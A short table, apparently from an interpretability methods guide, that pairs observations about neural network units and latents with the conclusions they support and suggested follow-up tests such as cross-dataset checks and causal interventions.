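| The ranking is stable, exceeds matched nulls and is correct for known units | The score measures polysemanticity for the kinds of concepts tested | Try other datasets, weaker activations and words with several meanings |
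| The examples show clear concepts that differ between datasets | The unit responds to each concept within its dataset | Test each description on the other dataset |
| The ranking is stable with each encoder but differs between encoders | The unit ranks high or low with a particular encoder | Find inputs for which the encoders' descriptions disagree |
| Latents don't recur, but the space they span does | The activations contain a reproducible subspace | Change activations within the subspace and measure the output |
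| Patches from a cluster raise the unit's activation | These patches activate the unit | Repeat with low-scoring units and measure the network's output |
| Changing the unit alters the output as predicted, and control edits don't | The output depends on the unit for the tested inputs | Use naturally occurring activation values and trace the effect through later layers |
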